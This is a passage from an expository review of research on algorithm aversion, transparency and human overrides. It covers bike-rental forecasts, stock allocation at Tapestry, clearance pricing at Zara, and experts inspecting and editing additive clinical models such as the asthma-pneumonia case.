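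Participants in the test-score studies had no information about how the model worked. Someone who can see that a model treats rain and rush hour sensibly may worry less about its mistakes and so not need to adjust it. Understanding the model may instead help people make better adjustments, in which case transparency and control would work best together. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered experiment with 280 people.

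### From six curves to a forecast

Bohlen and colleagues used public records of hourly bike rentals and a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve. The model had six features:

forecast = constant + f₁(hour) + f₂(type of day) + f₃(temperature) + f₄(humidity) + f₅(wind speed) + f₆(weather)

To read a curve, a person finds the feature's value on the horizontal axis and reads off how many bikes that value adds to or subtracts from the forecast. The constant is usually the average forecast, and average demand here was 190 bikes an hour. Suppose the curves add 140 bikes for 8 am, 5 for a working day, 50 for a warm temperature and 10 for clear weather, and subtract 20 for humidity and 5 for wind. The forecast is then 190 + 140 + 5 + 50 + 10 − 20 − 5, or 370 bikes. If the hour curve falls to 20 at 10 am, changing the hour from 8 am to 10 am lowers the forecast by 120 bikes,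 whatever the weather.

This simplicity limits the model, because it has to use the same hour curve every day of the week. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of the same rental data that has separate hour curves for working days and days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 bikes to the forecast on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A plain additive model blends the two effects. If five days in seven are working days, a simple average over the week is about +141, which is too low for working days and too high for days off. The type-of-day feature can't remove the morning rush from Sunday's forecast, because it shifts every hour by the same amount.

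A plain additive model is therefore likely to forecast too many rentals for 8 am on a Sunday. Anyone who sees its hour curve and knows when people commute could work that out and lower the forecast.

People may still find such curves hard to read. In a test from the paper with the separate hour curves, 25 people answered questions about how the forecast changes with the hour. They got 54% right with those curves and 34% with a display that used heat maps for pairs of features. Bohlen and colleagues' display was simpler, with one curve per feature. But in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) found with 57 participants that the number of peaks and dips in a curve predicts how much mental effort it takes to read. An hour curve that shows a morning and an evening rush has at least two peaks with a dip between them.

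### Choosing the model

The researchers recruited people online, and each person forecast rentals for 20 different hours. Participants learned that demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes and that the model was off by about 80 on average. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's curves or not, and to one of three rules for adjusting its forecasts. Under the strictest rule, people who used the model could not change its forecasts. Under the second, they could change each one by up to 50 bikes. Under both of these rules, people chose once, before they began, whether to use the model, and those who declined made all 20 forecasts without seeing the model's. Under the third rule, everyone saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely.

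Being able to adjust the forecasts made people more likely to choose the model. Of the 88 people who could change forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 65 (73.9%) chose the model, compared with 47 (51.1%) of the 92 who could not change them (p = .003). This closely matches the result for test scores, which came from a different task and a different kind of model.

Seeing the curves made little difference to whether people chose the model. Among those who had a choice, 62 of the 97 who saw the curves chose the model (63.9%), compared with 50 of the 83 who had not seen them (60.2%, p = .72). Bohlen and colleagues had expected transparency to increase use of the model, perhaps most among people who could not adjust it.

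### Errors in the forecasts

The table gives the average error in bikes per hour.

| Adjustment | Curves shown | Curves hidden | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Free | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |
| All participants | 108.8 | 115.9 | 112.3 |

People who could adjust the forecasts made significantly smaller errors than people who could not. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of model. If the 47 people who accepted the forecasts unchanged were off by about 80 bikes, the 45 who declined them under the same rule must have been off by nearly 180 for the average error to be 128.3.

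Even people who could adjust the model's forecasts freely were off by about 100 bikes, so on average they, like the apartment participants, would have done better to copy the model. Letting people adjust forecasts makes some forecasts less accurate but persuades more people to use the model.

People who saw the curves had smaller errors under all three rules, but the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = .09), and the experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. The overall average errors, 108.8 bikes with curves and 115.9 without, slightly understate the gap because more people with curves were in the groups that could not adjust forecasts (52 against 40), where errors were largest. Weighting the three rules equally gives averages of 108.0 and 117.7, which widens the gap from about 7 bikes to nearly 10.

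The effect of the curves showed no sign of depending on the rule about adjustment (p was about 0.8). If understanding the model made people better at adjusting it, the curves should have helped most where people could adjust. The gap was largest, at 15 bikes, where they could not, but the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance.

### The people who beat the model

Sixty-eight of the 280 participants were more accurate than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as evidence that seeing a model's forecasts lets people find and correct its shortcomings. They therefore judged people by their errors rather than by how far they deviated from the model, because measuring deviation would have counted helpful corrections as aversion.

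Having the forecasts clearly helped. By the published counts, 165 people could see and change the forecasts. If 67 of them succeeded, the success rate would be about 41%. Only one of the people who declined the model and worked alone beat it.

But a person can beat the model over 20 forecasts without finding its mistakes. Someone who makes small random changes to each forecast will be about as accurate as the model, sometimes slightly more and sometimes slightly less. People who forecast without the model are much less accurate, so they have almost no chance of beating it by luck. Some of the 67 may well have noticed faulty forecasts, such as a commuter rush on a Sunday, but we can't tell from the total how many did and how many were lucky. The total also includes both people who had seen the curves and people who had not, so it is not evidence for transparency.

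The researchers reported only average errors over all 20 hours, so the bike experiment does not show whether the curves helped people recognise when a particular forecast was wrong. They could have tested for this skill by looking separately at the forecasts that were badly wrong, as in the apartment experiments.

### What one look at the curves could do

Participants saw the curves once, when they first read about the model and before they knew they would have to choose whether to use it. They had little reason to study the curves, and the researchers did not measure whether they did. Bohlen and colleagues add that the curves describe the model in general, but a person adjusting a forecast needs to know how the model produced it for that particular hour. A list of six contributions beside each forecast would have shown this without changing the model.

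The result for model choice therefore applies to people who have had only a brief introduction to a transparent model. It gives little reason to expect the same from people who use a model's curves every day or can look at them while deciding.

The design also limits what can be learned about correction from the errors. Nobody could correct a forecast under the strictest rule, and only people who had chosen the model could under the 50-bike rule. The cleanest comparison is among the 100 people with free adjustment, because they all saw every forecast and were randomly assigned to see the curves or not. The gap in error between those two groups was 6 bikes, about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

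The curves could also have helped people who declined the model, because someone who remembers that rentals peak at 8 am and in the early evening can use that pattern in their own forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the smaller errors, and people in the apartment pilot seem to have learned from their model in the same way.

The experiment also did not test people after they had seen the model make a mistake, when aversion is strongest. Participants knew its average error but had not seen it get a forecast wrong before they chose. After a bad miss, curves might matter more because they could show that it had an understandable cause, or they might reveal a fault that permanently discourages people from using the model. In the third test-score study, people did receive feedback before choosing again, and more than 80% still used the model in some form. That study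 did not show people the model's workings, so it did not test whether seeing them would help people keep using a model after a mistake.

### Displays that people can explore

Bohlen and colleagues suggest that people might benefit more from interactive curves, which let them change an input and watch the forecast change. They cite Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), *Interpretability, Then What?*, which describes an interactive editor for the curves of additive models. Its evaluation with data scientists had seven participants, all volunteers recruited through the online forum of a software library for such models. An evaluation like this can show whether specialists find a tool usable, but not whether it helps ordinary users more than a static curve does.

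Nobody seems to have repeated the bike experiment with interactive curves. The closest test used a different transparent model and measured understanding. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed 199 people a linear model that sorted university applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others could only browse fixed profiles. Some people in both conditions also saw a bar chart of how the weighted features added up.

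On a 12-question quiz, people who could explore the model got about two more answers right, and people who could see its workings got about one more. People who could do both averaged about 7.5, compared with 4.6 for people who had only a list of the features. Those who could explore the model without seeing its workings scored about 6.9, while those who saw the workings in a static display scored 6.0. Trying out inputs may therefore teach people more about a model than reading its calculation does. Exploring took nearly five minutes longer, and neither kind of display changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

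People who explore a model also get more information about it, because they see its output for each new input they try. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of controlling the exploration. Their 64 participants studied an opaque classifier through examples of small changes that would alter its decision. All of them could ask for new examples, but only some could set which features the examples were allowed to change and how much each feature counted. Those with this control understood the classifier no better, and they reported the most mental effort and frustration. The gains in the admissions study may therefore have come from seeing more cases, which a well-chosen static set could also provide.

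Interactive displays have also done little to improve decisions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let people change the inputs to an AI system and see how its predictions changed. The tasks were to predict whether defendants would reoffend and to identify people's professions from short biographies. Participants did not make better decisions with the interactive version, although those predicting reoffending were more likely to call the AI's help useful.

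In an exploratory analysis of the reoffending task, people with the interactive version were more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to name the features that mattered most statistically. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suspect that exploring the system reinforced beliefs people already held. Someone who thinks age matters can change the age, see the prediction change and take that as confirmation, without trying the features that matter more.

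## Stock allocation with two algorithms at a fashion company

Participants in the bike experiment had one short session with the model and little at stake. In a company, staff may get an algorithm's advice every week on decisions they have made for years, and their choices affect sales. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied such staff at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. A store that gets too few loses sales, and one that gets too many is left with stock that another store could have sold.

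### Three weeks of sales or sixteen

For half of the decisions, allocators got advice based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that looked for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays.

Anyone can follow a weighted average. Suppose a store sold 10 handbags three weeks ago, 14 the week after and 18 last week, and the algorithm gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented):

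recommendation = 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.5 × 18 = 15.2

When the transparent algorithm recommends 15 bags, the allocator can tell that most of that number comes from last week's sales. The machine-learning model might also recommend 15, but the allocator could not trace that number to any particular week.

Allocators accepted the opaque model's advice more often and got better results with it. When allocators used the readable average, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer units and took in less revenue, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school, where Kellogg is a professor. DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed similarly, so they were surprised that people did worse with the one they could understand. Their abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size,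 and limits the finding to conditions in which staff felt very uncertain.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

To explain the result, the researchers held 31 interviews with ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. Both algorithms gave advice that conflicted with allocators' first judgements. When the conflicting advice came from the readable average, allocators tried to work out why, and often made up a story connecting the sales figures to the recommendation, which gave them a reason to overrule it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because people reject a recommendation after overestimating how well they understand a complex process.

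In the handbag example, an allocator might remember a street festival near the store last week and decide that the 18 sales were a fluke. Replacing 18 with 14 gives 13.2, so the allocator sends 13 bags. If the festival caused the extra sales, this is a good correction. But if the bag is becoming more popular and 17 customers want one, the store sells 13 when it could have sold 15.

The allocator in this example understands the formula perfectly but misunderstands demand. The formula shows how last week's sales entered the total, but not why they were high. Being able to read a simple model can therefore make people feel they understand the thing it predicts.

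Such mistakes are also hard to learn from. If the store sells all 13 bags, its sales record doesn't show how many more customers would have bought one, so an allocator who sent too few may see only that the bags sold well.

The interviews make this mechanism believable, but they can't show how many overrides it caused. The researchers held them after seeing the result, and people's explanations of their own decisions may leave out other reasons. Researchers could test the mechanism more directly by asking allocators to record their reason for each override and how sure they were of it, then checking how often the confident overrides were right.

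### Trust borrowed from colleagues

Allocators had less opportunity to question the opaque model, but they also had reason to trust it because they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm": people who are unsure what to do take guidance from others with the same knowledge and experience.

This trust is partly sensible, because colleagues who have tested a model may have caught its worst faults, and they know which mistakes matter in the job. But their involvement gives allocators a reason to trust the model in general and doesn't help them tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If the colleagues had approved a poor model, the same trust would have led allocators to follow poor advice.

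Other experiments suggest that human involvement can affect people's use of an algorithm without making it easier to understand. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, summarises one in which participants estimating Airbnb prices took more of an algorithm's advice when the researchers described the algorithm as incorporating human expertise. In a field experiment on investment advice, customers were more willing to take AI-based advice when a human adviser was involved, though not because they thought the adviser improved the advice. But labelling the apartment-price model a "Human Expert" made no difference.

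Colleagues can also reduce trust in an algorithm. In a field study described in the same overview, ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when other drivers were doing something different.

### Several differences at once

The Tapestry result does not isolate the effect of transparency. The algorithms also differed in how much sales history they used, whether they accounted for promotions and holidays, how complex they were, and how colleagues were involved. Randomly assigning decisions to the algorithms would not solve this, because the algorithms would still differ in all these ways. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the opaque model's higher acceptance to a combination of colleagues' involvement and allocators' inability to question the model.

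A cleaner test would give every allocator recommendations from the three-week average but show only some of them the formula. The company could also tell half of each group that colleagues had helped develop the algorithm. It could then measure the effect of seeing the formula separately from the effect of being told that colleagues were involved.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment at a European public employment agency that came closer to this design. Counsellors assessed jobseekers' risk with an opaque model, which they could override. From October 2019 to June 2020, some saw only the model's assessment, while others also saw the six features that contributed most to it. This was a post-hoc explanation, however, and did not show the model's own calculation. The paper warns that when an explanation agrees with what a counsellor already believes,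 it can raise the counsellor's confidence without good reason and bias the decision.

At Tapestry, the claim that people overrode the average too often is especially open to question because the average ignored promotions and holidays. An allocator who knew about a sale next weekend had a good reason to send more stock than the average recommended, which is a broken-leg case. The opaque model already used such information, so allocators had fewer good reasons to override it. Even sensible allocators would probably have overridden the average more often.

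Their worse results suggest that many of the overrides were not sensible. But that inference depends on how good the two algorithms' original recommendations were for those decisions. Two models can perform equally well overall while one does worse just before holidays, when a mistake loses more sales.

A company can measure the effect of overrides directly by blocking a random subset of them and carrying out the rest. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used this approach in two field experiments at a large European online retailer, where managers could propose changes to prices set by an algorithm. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. Tapestry could run a similar test by taking the cases where an allocator wanted to send 13 bags instead of 15, sending 15 in a random half of them, and comparing sales.

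### Too many overrides and too few

The allocators moved away from good predictions, which is the reverse of over-reliance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the apartment model's weights stayed too close to its bad predictions. Seeing a calculation can plausibly cause either mistake, because a person may find it convincing and accept a wrong answer, or think they have found a gap in it and reject a right one.

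Prior opinions probably matter here. In the apartment experiments where transparency did harm, people had not committed to a price before they saw the model's calculation. The allocators were experienced, and the advice contradicted what they already thought, so they had a motive to look for a flaw and knew enough about the business to come up with one.

*Algorithm Augmented Work*, a study of corporate IT support workers, argues that experienced people are better at spotting an algorithm's inaccurate predictions but also more averse to its accurate ones. It predicts that people with moderate experience will do best with an algorithm, because the benefit of further experience shrinks over time while the aversion grows.

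An allocator who sees three weeks of sales could also make both mistakes, rejecting good advice after an unusual week and accepting bad advice when demand rises slowly. Allocators will tend to override the advice after an unusual week because it is easy to think of a story for it. The average may be most wrong when demand has risen slowly over four months, but three weeks of figures hardly show such a rise.

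A company that counts only overrides would miss this, since the total might look reasonable. It would also have trouble choosing a remedy, because telling staff to trust the average more would prevent some bad overrides after unusual weeks but make it even less likely that anyone would notice the slow rise.

Showing people an algorithm's reasoning does not always make their overrides worse. The *Management Science* overview describes a field experiment on loan applications that varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four versions, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The gains were larger when evaluators treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. Those overrides may have worked partly because a contradiction is better evidence of a fault than a story about last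 week's sales.

### Pricing advice at Zara

Managers at the Spanish fashion company Zara rejected an algorithm's good advice for a reason largely unrelated to how the algorithm reached it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied seven clearance sales, in which the managers for each country decided every week how far to cut prices. A new system forecast demand and recommended prices to maximize revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

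Managers could override the system, but Zara expected them to follow it because their bonuses depended on revenue. In the winter 2010 clearance sale, managers followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where the stores were franchises. The system typically recommended leaving a price unchanged, while managers typically cut it by about 20%.

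Managers were still using their old rule. They divided the remaining stock by weekly sales to estimate how long it would last, and cut the price if it would not sell out before the sale ended. Suppose a store has 600 shirts priced at €20, sells 50 a week and has eight weeks left. The shirts would take 12 weeks to sell, so a manager using the old rule would cut the price. If sales rise to 75 a week at €12, the store sells all 600 shirts and takes in €7,200. If it had kept the price at €20, it would have sold only 400 shirts but taken in €8,000.

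The data fit this explanation. In countries with Zara-owned stores, managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the advice for every extra week that stock would take to sell. They also overrode it more often when they had more prices to set, perhaps because the old rule included merging price groups to save work. Franchise managers followed the advice slightly more often when they had more prices to set.

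In summer 2011, Zara's system began to show managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the system's advice. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, so that managers could tell whether their current figure was good. Franchise managers then followed the advice about 9.5 percentage points more often.

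That estimate comes from a comparison with countries where Zara owned the stores, because the company changed everyone's screens at the same time:

estimated effect = change among franchises − change among Zara-owned stores

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They differed in several ways, and managers of Zara-owned stores had already helped improve the screens. Other changes at the franchises could therefore account for some of the 9.5 points.

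Among the quarter of managers who had followed the advice least, franchise managers' use of it rose by 15.3 points, while in the top quarter it fell by 4.7 points. The rise may exaggerate what the benchmark achieved, because people with unusually low or high figures tend to be closer to average the next time, whatever the company does. After the 2011 change, use of the advice among franchise managers in the top quarter fell by 16.1 points, even though the change had no significant average effect.

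Both changes showed managers the goal of the recommendations and how well they were meeting it, but no more of the algorithm's calculation. This may be more useful than a formula when people reject advice because they are pursuing a different goal, such as an empty stockroom. At Tapestry, a similar screen could show allocators how sales turned out after their past overrides, although it would still not count customers who found an empty shelf.

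Managers of Zara-owned stores all set prices at the company's headquarters, and they followed the system's advice more often than franchise managers did. Peer influence may explain the difference here too, but so may the fact that these managers had to use the system, even though they could reject its recommendations.

### What overrides cost and when they pay

IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that Zara managers who departed from the advice more often earned less revenue. This does not prove that the overrides lowered revenue, because managers in difficult markets might both override more and sell less. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the advice was good.

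People also fail to follow good advice out of inertia. In a study of hotel pricing in the *Management Science* overview, managers could leave prices unchanged with almost no effort, and they updated them too rarely. They knew useful things that the algorithm did not, but they lost more by not acting than they gained from that knowledge. Letting the algorithm set prices would have improved results substantially. Making the algorithm easier to understand would do little to help managers who don't get round to changing a price.

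Human judgement did raise profits, by 4.92% on average, in a large field experiment at a US chain of car-parts shops, which the same overview summarises. People there adjusted the forecasts that went into a stock algorithm and left the final calculation to the algorithm. Their adjustments helped most with high-margin products, products from large suppliers and products with few past sales for an algorithm to learn from. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) proposes a similar division of work for a car-parts retailer, in which buyers would use their knowledge of the market to choose which products to stock, and the algorithm would decide how many go to each store.

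## Experts looking for faults in a whole model

The allocators at Tapestry and the managers at Zara judged an algorithm's advice one decision at a time. Experts can also inspect the whole model for faults, before anyone uses it or in a later review. A fault is a part of the model that makes its output unsuitable for a class of cases, whereas an error is a wrong output in one case, such as too high a price for an apartment.

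A model with no faults will still make errors, because its inputs never include all the relevant facts. A model can also have a dangerous fault while its predictions closely match past records, so counting errors won't always reveal the fault.

Reviewers who inspect a whole model avoid some of the difficulties people had in the earlier experiments. They can take their time, usually know the subject, and do the work once instead of for every case. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) argue that clinicians often have no time to check an explanation for each patient. With a transparent model, clinicians could check the whole calculation once and then use the model's predictions.

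### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model was a set of readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

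Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die if treated at home and 5% would die in intensive care (both numbers are invented). Nearly all of them got intensive care, so their death rate in the hospital's records is about 5%, compared with 11% for all pneumonia patients. A model fitted to those records correctly predicts 5%. But if the hospital uses that prediction to decide who can go home, it will send asthmatic patients home, where their risk of death is 20%.

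Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because the same treatment practice shaped those records. Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on the model's use. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

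The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but they had probably learned the same asthma pattern. The team could have corrected them for asthma but did not know what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they had received aggressive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression, even though its ranking accuracy on one dataset was only 0.77, compared with 0.86 for a neural network. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

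Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of the project's patients. It had one term for each of 46 features and ten more for pairs of features. Its ranking accuracy was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.849 of the best opaque model they tried. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised the patterns for lung disease and chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains them too.

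This demonstration was not a controlled comparison, but it shows that people can find a dangerous fault by reading a model, since the 1990s team noticed the asthma rule, which nobody had planted. By 2015, however, the researchers knew about asthma in advance, and they had not confirmed their suspicions about the other two terms. The treatment explanation also rests partly on judgement. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said the pattern was probably real and the hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately.

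Someone could have found the asthma pattern in a neural network by changing the asthma feature and watching the predictions, but only if they had thought to test it. A transparent model shows every term, including those nobody thought to test. Post-hoc methods can list an opaque model's most important features, but the list may be wrong. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied LIME to a transparent model whose most important features were known. The reported overlap implies that LIME identified only about six of the top ten.

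### Editing a term

Because an additive model sums its terms, an expert can change one without changing the others. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −1.5, which the logistic curve converts to an 18% risk of death. An asthma term of −0.4 lowers the total to −1.9 and the predicted risk to 13%. If the hospital admits only patients with a predicted risk above 15%, it would send this patient home because of the asthma term. Setting that term to zero restores the predicted risk to 18%, and changing it to +0.4 raises the risk to 25%.

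GAM Changer, the editor described in *Interpretability, Then What?*, lets people make such changes without writing code. They select part of a curve and raise it, flatten it, smooth it or force it to keep rising. The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy and which groups of patients it affects most, and records every change.

The research team and a physician used it to edit the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero and smoothed out a sudden jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87. They also raised the curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this last edit affected 28 people and wrongly moved two survivors into the high-risk group. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, so someone checking only that figure could easily miss an edit that harms a small group.

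Another physician on the team edited a model that predicts children's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103°F and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors gave these children fever medicine and waited to see whether it worked, which delayed sepsis treatment until after the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that nobody would think these children were healthier than they were. The physician also raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures, preferring extra false alarms to missed cases.

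Experts could not find every problem with this model by reading its curves. The training data recorded whether doctors had treated a child for sepsis, not whether the child had it. If doctors missed some cases, those children appear in the data as not needing treatment, and every curve could still look medically reasonable.

Seven data scientists evaluated the tool by using it on a loan model for about an hour each. On seven-point scales, they rated it 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. But the researchers had given them a list of suggested edits, so the sessions did not test whether they could find faults unaided. The sessions showed that experts can edit a model and like doing so. The researchers assumed that these edits help, but did not measure whether edited models led to better decisions. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for use in a large hospital and monitor its performance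 there.

### How a sensible edit can be wrong

The data scientists disagreed about what to change, even when they interpreted a pattern the same way. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as a borrower's debts went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still raised the score for low debt, one to make the curve run in a single direction and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third would have consulted finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend.

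Even the asthma term has no obviously correct value. Setting it to zero treats asthma as neither raising nor lowering risk, though doctors consider it a serious risk factor. The records can't supply a better value, because they contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If that explains part of their low death rate, some of them may be at lower risk when they reach the hospital, and a large positive term would overstate their risk.

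Accuracy on past records also can't show whether an edit improves the model. Correcting the asthma term will probably make the model fit those records worse, and so will a careless edit that removes a genuine pattern.

Terms for related features are especially easy to misread. Hegselmann and colleagues had a model with one curve for a patient's total score on a consciousness scale and others for the separate parts of that score. Nobody could interpret one of these curves without the rest. For a simpler example, suppose a model uses two blood-pressure readings taken a minute apart, with weights of +3 and −2. The readings are nearly always equal, so together they contribute about 1 × the blood pressure. If a doctor deletes the second term because its weight seems to have the wrong sign, the contribution rises to 3 × the blood pressure.

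Deleting an odd term can also undo a valid correction. In the earlier example, where room temperature corrects for a faulty blood-pressure monitor, a doctor who removed the temperature term would make the predictions worse.

An edit may also leave part of a fault in place. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains that part of a feature's effect can move between its own curve and a term for a pair of features without changing any prediction. Explainable boosting machines, a popular type of additive model, have a training step that prevents this. Without such a step, someone could set the asthma curve to zero and still leave some of the asthma effect in a term for asthma and age.

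### Planted problems that data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that people often overlook a model's faults, although the pneumonia story suggests that faults stand out once people can see the model's terms. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task that used 1994 census data to predict who earned more than \$50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model. Six, chosen at random, received an additive model, and the other five received an opaque model with SHAP explanations.

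| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on 1994 data proposed for use today | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The researchers report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. The last two problems were not hidden in the features, and the questions came close to raising them directly. Across all participants, the first four problems were noticed in 11 of 44 chances. The scoring was generous because any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also directed people to the affected features.

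Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the additive model's curve. One participant who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that the spike made sense. Some participants also trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, much as Tapestry's allocators trusted an algorithm their colleagues had tested.

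This part of the research was observational. Everyone worked with a display, so the results can't show whether the displays helped people find problems or distracted them. The groups were also too small to usefully compare the additive model with SHAP.

A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists did make a controlled comparison, randomly assigning participants to the additive model or the opaque model with SHAP. The researchers also showed about half of the participants, chosen at random, displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

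People with the additive model answered more questions about the displays correctly, felt more confident that they understood them and reported less mental effort. With the rearranged names, they were also rightly less confident than the SHAP users that the model was reasonable. But few people in any group explicitly mentioned suspicions about the data or the model, and the groups did not differ significantly in this.

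Depending on the display, only 2% to 6% of participants could accurately explain what its scores meant, and 48% to 55% did not understand them at all. Even so, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not for use, and rearranging the names made no significant difference to these ratings. The published figures don't show how many people both misread a display and approved the model, but ratings tended to be higher among people who read the displays less accurately and lower among those with more experience of machine learning.

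The survey compared an additive model with a different, almost equally accurate model explained by SHAP, so it could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model. Participants also saw the results of other people's exploration and could not investigate the data themselves. A team responsible for a real model might have examined it more thoroughly.

### Doctors deciding which curves to keep

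Data scientists may miss faults because they don't know the subject. Hegselmann and colleagues asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review eight terms of an additive model that predicted death in intensive care. The researchers considered four of the terms consistent with medical knowledge and four contrary to it.

After a ten-minute video, the doctors judged 83% of statements about the terms correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. One statement was that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. Medical specialists got 89% right and junior doctors 78%. The doctors typically felt "certain" that they understood the terms, and they read the medically implausible ones about as well as the plausible ones.

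The doctors hardly agreed on which terms to keep. Their agreement score was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If they had all rejected the four implausible terms and kept the other four, the score would have been 1. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards, and that some kept doubtful terms but planned to treat the output with caution. The researchers themselves had found it hard to decide which terms contradicted medical knowledge, so the correct choices may not have been clear.

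The study had no opaque model for comparison and did not measure whether the doctors' choices improved predictions or care. It provides evidence that doctors can read such curves, but little that they can reliably find faults in them. Making the model small enough to review also lowered its ranking accuracy, from 0.872 with 714 features to 0.850 with 34 features and a limited number of pairs.

For a later model, some of the same researchers had reviewers decide together. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) describe how two senior physicians and the developer inspected every term of a model for patients leaving intensive care. They agreed in advance on what counted as a problem, discussed each term and removed those with serious problems. The final model's ranking accuracy was 0.680,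 about the same as an opaque model's 0.665.

Agreeing on criteria is a sensible response to the earlier disagreement, but the three reviewers decided jointly, so we can't tell whether another team would have removed the same terms. This study too is a demonstration, showing that a hospital can review and prune a model without an obvious loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that doing so makes patients safer.

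### Planted faults in a controlled experiment

A randomised experiment tested clinicians with deliberately biased models, but the clinicians judged single cases and the models were opaque. Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the likely cause. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to Healthcare Dive, the biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

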